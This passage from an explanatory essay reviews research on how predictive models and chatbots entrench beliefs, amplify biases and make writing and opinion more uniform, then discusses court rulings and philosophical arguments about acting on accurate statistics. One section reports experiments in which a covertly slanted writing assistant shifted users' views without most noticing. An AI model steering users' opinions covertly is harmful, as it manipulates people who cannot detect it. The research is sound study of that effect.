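| Half copy, but the model does not affect what the other people think | 7.7 |
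| Half copy, and developers never retrain the model | Never |

In the last case, the model keeps repeating the original opinion, and average opinion moves about 9% of the distance and then stops. Entrenchment is therefore much weaker with yearly retraining than in a system like the one at St George's, which scored applicants by rules from the 1970s.

The 13.5-year figure assumes that people who judge for themselves start each year from the average of all judgements, including the copied ones. If they ignore the copies, the change takes 7.7 years, only about a year longer than it would without the model. Most of the delay therefore depends on whether people absorb the model's predictions. The example also treats the 10% as fixed, though some people might notice that the model is out of date and reject the old norm faster. The arithmetic is the same whichever norm is better, so such a model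 would also slow a society that was becoming more prejudiced.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a more general version. If *h* is the model in use, the average outcome in the new data is

α*f*\* + β*h*

Here *f*\* is a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, α is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback. Hardt calls *f*\* the stable signal. In Hardt's example of a video site, *f*\* could be a video's quality, while β*h* is the extra viewing it gets because the site predicted that people would watch it and displayed it prominently. If β is between 0 and 1, plain retraining always ends at *f*\* × α/(1 − β), whatever the first model was.

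In the opinion example, *f*\* is the new norm, α is 0.05 and β is 0.95, of which 0.5 comes from copying and 0.45 from people's ordinary slowness to change. The formula's end point is exactly the new norm, so the model delays the change but does not prevent it. If everyone copied the model, α would be zero and opinion would not change.

Hardt also proves that developers can handle feedback stronger than this by adding a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero. Retraining then settles on a scaled version of the stable signal, which is whatever would persist without the model. That signal may be false or unfair. If people would still dislike a hairstyle without the model, retraining will settle on predictions that reflect their dislike.

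### What people learn from search results

Several experiments have tested whether people absorb a pattern from a computer's output. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of 37 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. The results tended to show a higher proportion of men in countries that an international index rated as more gender-unequal (a standardised coefficient of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match). Repeating the search in 52 countries three months later gave 0.50. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, and about half for Iceland and Finland.

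They then tested 130 Americans on four little-known occupations, such as peruker, a maker of wigs. For each one, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do it, saw a page of image results, and answered again. The pages showed either nine men for every woman, as in the most unequal countries, or equal numbers of men and women.

At the start, most participants expected a man. After seeing pages with equal numbers of men and women, participants named a woman in 58% of answers, compared with 31% after pages with mostly men. They also chose between a male and a female applicant for a job in each occupation, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after the equal pages.

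Pages with mostly men did not significantly change participants' existing assumption compared with seeing no images, while pages with equal numbers of men and women reversed it. This resembles entrenchment without amplification, but only in comparison with a search engine that shows equal numbers. In a further experiment with 137 people, however, pages with nine men for every woman made the assumption somewhat stronger.

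Effects on familiar occupations seem to be smaller. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the share of men and women in an occupation by about 7%. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans search Google for images of occupations, for descriptions of occupations in news articles, or, in a control group, for unrelated things. All of them then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women, from 0 (neutral) to 1 (the maximum). The images were more gendered than the articles by 0.42, but people who searched for images reported associations only 0.06 stronger than people who searched for articles. Three days later, the image group also showed stronger unconscious associations than the control group on a follow-up test. The researchers call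 this result suggestive, because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is.

The images in that study were an inaccurate record of the workforce, with a stronger skew towards men across 685 occupations than the American census showed. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found a clearer distortion of age. According to the census, women and men in the American workforce do not differ systematically in age. But in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women looked younger than men, and nine language models also associated women with younger ages. In an experiment with 459 people, looking up images of occupations strengthened this bias in their beliefs and hiring preferences.

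The researchers also had ChatGPT write résumés for people with male and female names. According to a summary by Nature Asia, it wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When asked to rate the résumés, it scored older men above women. Résumés like these could enter a later model's training data if applicants used them, but the researchers did not track whether this happened.

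These findings support the claim that outputs influence beliefs, but they do not fit the premise of accurate data very well. Online images may accurately record what people publish and still misrepresent who does a job. A model trained on the census would show no general age gap between women and men in the workforce, and someone who learned from it might give up a false belief.

### A small bias that grows

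*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a three-stage experiment that traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people.

1. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
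2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer after each judgement, and could change their own. Before they met the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their first answers rose to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

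The final-stage figures include only answers people gave before seeing the classifier's output for that set. So participants had begun to judge faces as the classifier did, rather than just copying its answers.

Most of the growth in the second stage came from noise in the labels. The first group had been right only 63% of the time. When the researchers took correct labels and changed enough of them to create a bias of 3 percentage points, the classifier learned the same bias. When they used random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. With nothing else to learn from, a classifier that minimises errors always gives the more common label. Classifiers may therefore amplify a prejudice more when they are trained on erratic human judgements than on consistent ones.

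The researchers repeated the chain with people in place of the classifier. The people who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and the people who then saw those responses did not become significantly more biased.

In two further versions, participants saw the classifier's answers labeled as a person's, or a person's answers labeled as an AI's. The results bear directly on the authority premise, because participants changed their answers more often when they believed that an AI disagreed with them. When the classifier disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% if they thought it was a person. When the answers came from people, they did so 32% of the time if the answers were labeled as an AI's and 11% if they were labeled correctly. Both the AI label and the classifier's more biased answers contributed to the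 bias that participants learned.

People trusted the machine less in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment, but there they learned whether each borrower had repaid. In the face experiment, they were told only the classifier's judgment of how sad the faces were. They may also have reasonably expected a computer to be good at averaging 12 faces they had seen for half a second.

An experiment on social judgements used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. One hundred participants looked at sets of six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the program's images and 38% afterwards. The choices of a group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly. The researchers did not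 measure how long the effect lasted. They also did not train another model on the answers people gave after seeing a model's output, so the experiments tested every step of the feedback loop except the return of those answers to new training data.

### When a model corrects a belief

The same paper contains good evidence that predictors can make people less biased. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made large random errors. With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. With the correct one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In longer versions with 50 people each, both effects grew with practice.

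Participants thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. So people can learn as readily from a biased predictor as from a correct one, and may not notice when a biased one has influenced them.

This kind of correction works only when there is a fact for the model to predict correctly. Glickman and Sharot could also train a nearly unbiased face classifier, with 96% accuracy, because they had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs and knew which sets were sadder. Accurate figures on repayment or job performance could correct a manager who believes that a group does worse than it really does, but not one who is right about the figures and thinks they reflect the group's nature. If the label is the raters' opinion of a hairstyle, users of a perfectly accurate model will learn that opinion.

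### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots could in principle influence both people's beliefs and their own later training data, because people read their answers and companies train new versions on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback leads populations to settle on beliefs, possibly false ones, that new evidence can no longer change.

In one mathematical model, each person repeatedly makes a noisy measurement of some quantity and tells the same AI system what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence again. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

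What happens next depends on trust. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Each round multiplies the confidence already in the loop, while new measurements only add to it, so accidents in the early measurements end up outweighing all later evidence. If the product is below 1, the group reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a report that sums up a larger crowd. People who knew that the AI was repeating their own views could also discount it and avoid the error.

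The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an expert but only summarised what the hundred believed. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the opinions converged near one end of the range. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group began divided, with an average opinion near the middle, but after 200 rounds nearly all held a similar, extreme view.

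The group lost variety, but this does not show a prevailing norm surviving, since the group abandoned its original balance. The result also depends heavily on the set-up, because the simulated people received instructions about how far to trust the expert and got no new evidence from the world that might have changed their minds.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart in the tree the concepts tended to be. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

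Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. The researchers also had data for three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, and they checked whether the trend changed suddenly on those dates. On their main measure, it turned downwards all three times. They argue that other influences on what people write usually change gradually, so a sudden turn on these dates suggests that the new version caused it.

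A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for time, language and other differences. All six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

Even a definite drop on those dates could have several explanations. A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse more requests, and people may change what they ask for without changing what they believe. The loop could explain the drop only if the new version had learned from beliefs that earlier versions influenced, and the chat logs contain no information about that. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not certain why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as early-stage.

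They suggest randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for only some users. Either experiment could establish whether the answers change people's beliefs. To test the whole loop, researchers would also have to train separate models on what each group later wrote, and see whether the old opinion lasted longer in one group than the other.

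## Whether shared models make writing and opinion more alike

A population can lose variety without anyone becoming more prejudiced. Suppose a million people writing condolence letters accept the same suggested sentence. Each letter may be better than its writer would have managed alone, and no group has suffered discrimination. The only loss, if there is one, is that the letters are more alike. The usual objections to prejudice do not explain why that would be harmful, so an objection to conformity needs a separate argument.

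### Mill's case against conformity

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that conformity harms both the person who would have lived differently and everyone else. He thought that people develop their judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them, and that someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom makes no choice. He also thought that people differ in what is good for them. He wrote that a coat fits only if it is made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and he doubted that a life was easier to fit.

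When unusual people conform, everyone else loses the chance to learn from what they would have tried. Mill wanted different "experiments of living" because some would lead to better practices that others could copy. He added that even good customs become mechanical unless original people keep questioning them.

These reasons depend to different degrees on variety being useful. Other people benefit only if they learn something from the experiments. The argument about the coat requires only that variety be useful to the person who differs. The argument about choice does not require variety at all, though it still depends on usefulness in a broad sense, because Mill based all of these arguments on human well-being. On that ground, he would object to a million people who copied different opinions from different sources, but not to a million who each thought hard and reached the same opinion.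 Measuring how similar people's writing has become therefore cannot settle whether they still choose for themselves.

Mill worried that people of different ranks and trades, who had once lived in different worlds, now "read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". Today, hundreds of millions of people get writing help from a few language models. These models learn to produce typical text, and their output may become more typical still when raters reward what is familiar.

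### Style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), is the largest study of style, covering more than 880,000 texts. The researchers used most of these to make comparisons over time: 318,490 short stories from a Reddit forum, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the proportion of different words and the average distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated how much the scores varied among texts from the same month.

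The variance declined in all three collections after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Other things also changed in those years, so the researchers tried to isolate the effect of language models. They accounted for earlier trends, which mattered for the abstracts because their variance was already falling before the release and fell faster afterward. They also used a detector to estimate the share of each month's texts written by a model. Adding this share to past variance improved predictions of later variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

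This kind of prediction cannot rule out another cause affecting both the use of AI and the variety of the writing. The test on the stories also looked back up to 20 months, although the data end only two years after ChatGPT's release. In the news articles, much of the decline was a sudden drop when ChatGPT was released. Few reporters can have been using it by then, so something else may have caused the drop.

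An experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 of the stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all written before ChatGPT, and had three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) rewrite them with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". Only the rewriting could have changed these texts. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50%, while the meaning stayed much the same. There were exceptions, such as a 23% rise in variance when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

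The figure of 21 to 50% applies to texts that a model has rewritten in full, so it does not measure how much variety written English has lost. Real users reject some suggestions and edit others. All three models are also several generations old.

The researchers then tested whether rewriting makes people sound like a particular kind of author. They trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from the original texts and applied the same classifiers to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on average, and the classifiers' new errors tended to label authors as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. Sourati and colleagues conclude that models amplify patterns associated with dominant characteristics.

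The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the loss of variety. The evidence on age, sex and party comes from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, in a collection that goes back to the 1870s, and sounding like a Democrat in Congress does not obviously count as sounding dominant. The classifier for age was weak even on the original speeches, scoring 0.35 when guessing would score 0.24 and a perfect classifier would score 1. A classifier may also default to one answer when it is given text unlike its training data.

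Losing these traces of identity can protect people. An employer who cannot tell that a woman wrote a letter cannot mark her down for being a woman, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may reduce discrimination. But she gets this protection by writing like everybody else, so the same change can make a society's decisions less prejudiced and its writing more uniform.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined whose style people move towards when they write with AI suggestions. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some of each nationality, chosen at random, wrote with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

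On a measure of similarity in meaning and wording, where 1 is the maximum, Indian and American essays on the same topic averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indians toward the Americans' unassisted style (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved Americans toward the Indians' (*d* = 0.12). This may be partly because suggested text made up more of the Indians' essays (53%) than of the Americans' (42%). The effects are also less certain than the very small *p*-values imply, since each writer's essays appear in dozens of the compared pairs.

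The suggestions also changed how people wrote about their subjects. The model's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, but about the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). Those who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, for example, while assisted essays had more phrases like "joyous celebrations". Emails to the boss contained few obvious cultural references, but a classifier could identify the writer's country from 83% of unassisted emails. It could do so from only 60% of assisted ones, where always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the result, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

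### Ideas

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more varied, but the ideas became more alike, both within an essay and between essays. In three controlled experiments, using AI produced both changes.

The finding about words and that of Sourati and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. In the Reddit stories, news articles and abstracts, vocabulary also became richer on average after 2022, while the differences between texts shrank. If everyone's vocabulary becomes equally rich, each text is more varied than before, but the collection is more uniform.

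Raters judged the later application essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the varied wording, which outweighed the growing similarity of the ideas. Applicants therefore have a good reason to accept the help and little reason to consider the loss of variety, which mostly affects other people, as in Mill's argument about experiments.

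*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing creative work done with and without generative AI. Overall, AI made people's work more similar. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect (*d* = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the assisted work would be higher than one from the unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect remained after the researchers checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results.

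The effect was stronger when the task limited what counted as an answer. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of proposing ways to improve public transport, and describes listing creative uses for a paperclip as more open. A few of the studies also gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas were still more alike. That result would matter most for Mill's argument about judgement, because it suggests that the people changed as well as their texts, but too few studies have tested it to be sure.

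Seeing a model's ideas can make a group's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed people example ideas before they wrote their own, which then became examples for later participants. Groups that saw many AI-generated examples produced more diverse ideas than groups that saw only human ones. These participants saw the model's ideas alongside human ones and still had to write their own, which may be why the result differs from studies in which each person gets help from the same model. Overall, there is good evidence that AI assistance makes ideas more alike, but the effect is modest and depends on how people use the assistance.

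### Opinions

The evidence on moral and political opinion differs because the main experiments used models that researchers had deliberately slanted. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

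People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19).

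Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the slant also affected the posts of those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Most did not notice the slant, and even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. On Mill's account, people who adopt a view this way have not chosen it, whatever the view is.

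*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, so the effect extends to plainly moral questions. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

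However, a shift in average opinion does not necessarily make opinions more alike. An assistant that moves every user a tenth of the way towards its own view shrinks the spread of opinion by a tenth, but one that pushes every user the same distance in one direction changes the average but not the spread. In the experiment on social media, the two assistants pushed their users apart. Opinion across a society would converge only if most people used assistants with similar leanings, and if those assistants moved people on both sides towards their views.

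Popular models may well have similar leanings, since they learn from much of the same text, and most models that Eriksson and colleagues tested defaulted to their own picture of American manners. But an ordinary model's leaning is probably weaker than that of an assistant secretly instructed to argue one side, and the experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task. The closest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Qiu and colleagues, who tested the lock-in hypothesis on ChatGPT users' messages and found an ambiguous fall in variety. We therefore have good evidence that a shared assistant could make moral opinion more uniform, but very little that any has done so.

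### Why variety might survive

Mill expected mass education, trade and easier travel to make England uniform. All three increased greatly after 1859, yet English people today differ in religion, diet and family life in ways he would hardly have predicted. Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, similarly responds to current fears about AI by arguing that new subcultures keep forming. Once everyone uses a style, it no longer distinguishes anybody, so people who want to stand out or recognise one another have a reason to abandon it.

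Writers appear to avoid some words once they are known to sound machine-made. Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve", a word ChatGPT overused, became rarer in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after commentators pointed it out in early 2024. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept spreading. People can avoid only the habits they notice, and few readers would notice that everyone's sentences had become equally complex. Speech may be changing too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's favourite words abruptly became more common in spontaneous conversation within two years of its release.

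Standing out is also easier for some people than for others. A teenager can invent slang to annoy adults with little risk, but someone writing to a boss or applying for a job has good reason to sound conventional. If many employers use the same screening model, applicants will often face the same criteria wherever they apply. New subcultures may keep a society varied as a whole without reducing the pressure on these people to conform.

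Developers and users can also ask models for more variety. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues' method of requesting several answers at once restores much of the variety that training removed. Cruder methods work less well. In an experiment described by PsyPost, making a model's word choices more random soon produced gibberish, and telling different chatbots to be bold and creative left their answers much alike. Context helps more. When Agarwal and colleagues tried out their autocomplete system, it made Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian setting, but it still suggested pizza and Christmas to people who had just begun writing.

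Variety that comes from the model would address some of Mill's concerns better than others. A user who asks for ten different drafts can choose one that suits them, much as Mill's buyer can find a coat that fits in a full warehouse, and other people may learn from the unusual drafts. But if a model picks at random among five views on the death penalty and each user accepts the one it offers, a survey would show plenty of disagreement even though the users had not made up their own minds.

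## Why acting on a true generalisation can still be wrong

The fifth premise of the argument about accurate data is that using a predictor can be wrong even if none of its predictions is false. For example, a bank that charges higher interest to a group that repays less often may have accurate figures, but according to this premise, accuracy is not always a sufficient defence. The premise also applies to predictions made without computers. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled against people who relied on mortality tables, or on a judge's expectation of how neighbours would behave, without finding that the predictions were mistaken.

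### Rulings against predictions that nobody had disproved

Linda and Anthony Sidoti, a white couple, divorced in Florida in May 1980, and a court gave her custody of their three-year-old daughter. The next year he asked for custody because she was living with a Black man, Clarence Palmore, whom she married two months later. The trial judge found no fault with either parent's devotion or housing, or with Palmore's respectability, and considered the father's resentment an insufficient reason to move the child. But a court counsellor had reported that the mother's way of life was "unacceptable to the father and to society". The judge gave the father custody, reasoning that the girl would otherwise suffer "social stigmatization", a phrase quoted in the law article *Palmore v. Sidoti*.

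The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1984. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion accepted that racial prejudice existed, that a child with a stepparent of another race might face pressures that other children did not, and that the state had a duty to protect her. But it held that a court could not take a child from her mother because of the harm that other people's prejudice might do. Burger wrote that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

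The ruling rests on the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts governments, not private firms, and the Court never had to establish how likely the harm was. Its reasoning still applies to a predictor of other people's approval. Suppose a shop trains a hiring model on accurate sales records, and customers have bought less from Black staff. If the shop follows the model, its customers' prejudice determines who gets a job there, even if nobody in the shop shares it.

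The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women the same monthly pension, but required women to contribute 14.84% more from their pay because women live longer on average and so collect more payments. This prediction had nothing to do with prejudice. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that both sides accepted the generalisation as "unquestionably true", but still ruled against the Department.

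Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, relied on the wording of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man. They had taken home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing back for it. Stevens also pointed out that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a non-white one, and that nobody could reasonably read the Act as allowing different take-home pay by race. He added that separate tables for men and women look like evidence of an innate difference, although part of the gap may exist because men smoke more. (Haslanger's observer, who attributes women's deference to their nature, makes the same kind of mistake.)

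Burger, who later wrote the opinion about the Sidotis' daughter, dissented from this part of the ruling. An employer can test whether a woman is strong enough for heavy work before hiring her, but nobody can know in advance how long she will live. He argued that where no individual test is possible, using reliable statistics treats people "as individually as it is possible to do".

Burger's point weakens the argument about individuals. Any price based on a group average overcharges somebody, and a higher price for smokers overcharges the smoker who lives to 95 in just the same way. Stevens did not object to averages in general, and he wrote that fairness between groups was a matter for the legislature. The decision therefore depends on Congress having ruled out certain groupings, and it does not explain why sex should be one of them and smoking should not.

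A 2004 European directive required member states to end differences between men's and women's insurance prices, but allowed exemptions where "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law. The Council of the European Union defended the exemption, arguing that men and women may present different risks, so different prices merely treat different situations differently.

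The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It held that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. The directive's purpose was equal prices, so it treated men and women as comparable, and an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. The exemption became invalid on 21 December 2012. The result did not depend on the accuracy of the statistics or on any general principle about accurate statistics. The same reasoning would not have applied if the directive had left insurance out.

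Kokott (2010), the Court's adviser in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had made a broader argument. She wrote that it would be plainly unacceptable for a health insurer to set prices by skin colour, even if the risk of skin cancer varied with it. She saw no reason to protect people less against discrimination by sex, which they also cannot choose. In her view, insurers use sex as a substitute for things that affect risk more directly, such as work, diet, drugs and sport, because sex is easier to record. She did not think convenience or cost could justify this.

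Insurers now have much more data about how people live, so they could use some of those direct causes instead of sex. That would answer Kokott's complaint about substitutes but might not make prices fair. Crooked Timber (2025) warns that data are more likely to contain errors about people who change their names, who in many societies tend to be women, and that background injustice affects people's circumstances. Even a perfect measure of someone's risk may therefore reflect injustice they have suffered.

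### Compounding an earlier injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that causes the disadvantages accurate data record. Better measurement can correct sexist managers' ratings of women, but when poor schools leave some people with fewer skills, a more accurate test will only show this more clearly.

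Her main example is a woman called Amy, whose partner has abused her. Amy wants life insurance, and victims of abuse are more likely to die during the term of a policy, even after leaving the abuser. Hellman's argument that the insurer should not charge her more has these steps:

1. Amy has suffered an injustice.
2. As a result, she is more likely to die soon. The insurer's prediction is correct.
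3. The insurer takes the abuse, or its direct effects, as its reason for charging her more. It has therefore involved itself in the injustice, and is not merely a bystander.
4. The higher price adds to the harm that the abuse has done to her, because she now also loses money by it.
5. When someone's action both uses an injustice in this way and adds to its harm, the action compounds the injustice, and this is a moral reason against it.
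6. Other reasons can outweigh this one, but here they do not, because insurers could spread the cost over all their customers.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Few decisions refer to an injustice as directly as this one does, so Hellman extends the principle to decisions based on an injustice's effects. For example, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks certain skills, and she lacks them because her school received an unjustly small share of public money. The employer may never think about her school, but it chose to select by those skills and can find out why some applicants lack them.

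With this extension, the principle covers much of what predictors do. In another example, employers have discriminated against Darnell because he is Black, so his income is low. A lender that does not want to penalise him for this replaces income with credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged his credit and his health, and men who earn less are less likely to marry. A model that searches for new predictors can easily find other effects of the same injustice, unless its designers specifically design it to avoid them.

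Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. If a man is violent because someone abused him as a child, his partner may leave him, even though leaving adds to the harm of that abuse. In hiring and lending, the principle may help only people who narrowly miss the standard. Hellman accepts that a single insurer that ignored whether applicants had been abused would lose customers to its competitors, so a law may be necessary. She cites a 2015 count of 42 American states that had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

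The principle does not explain the pension and insurance rulings. Women do not live longer because someone has treated them unjustly, so charging them more for a pension compounds no injustice. Applying the principle also requires a judgement about causes. Hellman thinks the best available evidence is enough for this, though the reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker when the cause is less certain. She is unsure whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune, as when a parole board holds a prisoner's upbringing in a family of criminals against him.

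### Eidelson's objections and his alternative

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate selection can be morally wrong but doubts that compounding injustice is the reason. He looks for other features of Hellman's examples that could explain why they trouble us, then considers cases without those features.

Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and many people think we should avoid adding to the burdens of anyone in that position. The same would apply if an illness had raised her risk. An insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing factor may also seem to accept it as a normal part of life. Eidelson uses another example to show that a decision can give this impression without making an old injury worse. A wealthy recent immigrant from Africa, who has suffered little racial injustice, is denied an opportunity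 because of a statistical generalisation about Black candidates. The decision does not worsen any earlier harm to her, but it is troubling in the same way.

Eidelson then considers cases that don't involve making use of an injustice. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test before releasing them early, and one man's score shows a tendency to violence that he has only because he was abused as a child. The trait would matter just as much in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, responsible and badly off. He also imagines a company that opens a shop wherever there is unmet demand. If the demand in one street is unmet because thieves robbed the existing shop, the company has no duty to wait for its competitor to recover.

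These cases matter because most useful predictors resemble the personality test. A person's employment history would help predict performance even in a just society, so a firm that uses it is not taking advantage of injustice. Eidelson reports that Hellman, in her reply, maintained that such cases do involve a wrong and suggested that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. The shop is a better test of this claim than the prisoner, because the danger to other people could outweigh a real reason in the prisoner's favour. Less is at stake with the shop, and it seems too much to say that the company wrongs its competitor by opening.

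Eidelson's own explanation concerns the effects of accurate selection on society. He argues that inequality does more harm when it is patterned, meaning that it follows lines such as race or gender, than when the same inequality is spread at random. Employers' low expectations of a group can be self-fulfilling, as in Coate and Loury's model. Because people's families, friends and neighbours often belong to the same group as they do, members of a disadvantaged group also lose contacts and help that would have led to opportunities. If the group is stigmatised, outsiders come to see its situation as normal or deserved. Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

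Choosing people by accurate predictions keeps such a pattern in place. The objection would hold even if an employer knew for certain who would perform best, because past disadvantage affects how well people perform. Real predictions add to the inequality through the conformism that comes from minimising error. People from disadvantaged groups who would do very well tend to have less in common with the other top performers, so a model is less likely to pick them out.

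On Eidelson's account, a selection rule can be objectionable even if it wrongs no particular applicant and the inequality didn't result from injustice. For example, a minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men. The rule doesn't compound an earlier injustice, but Eidelson can object to it because it helps keep women out of those jobs. He and Hellman both offer their accounts partly to explain disparate impact law, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it burdens one group more than another without sufficient need.

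His objection depends on consequences, so it no longer applies when changing the decision would make things worse. If a bank relaxed an accurate lending rule and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, its Black customers could end up worse off. The account also only partly fits the European ruling. Men cause more serious road accidents than women, so equal car insurance prices make women pay more than their group's risk would require, and it is hard to see how that reduces women's disadvantage. The account also doesn't obviously protect quiet candidates from managers who prefer assertive ones, unless quietness is correlated with gender, race or a similar trait.

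### Whether a belief can wrong someone

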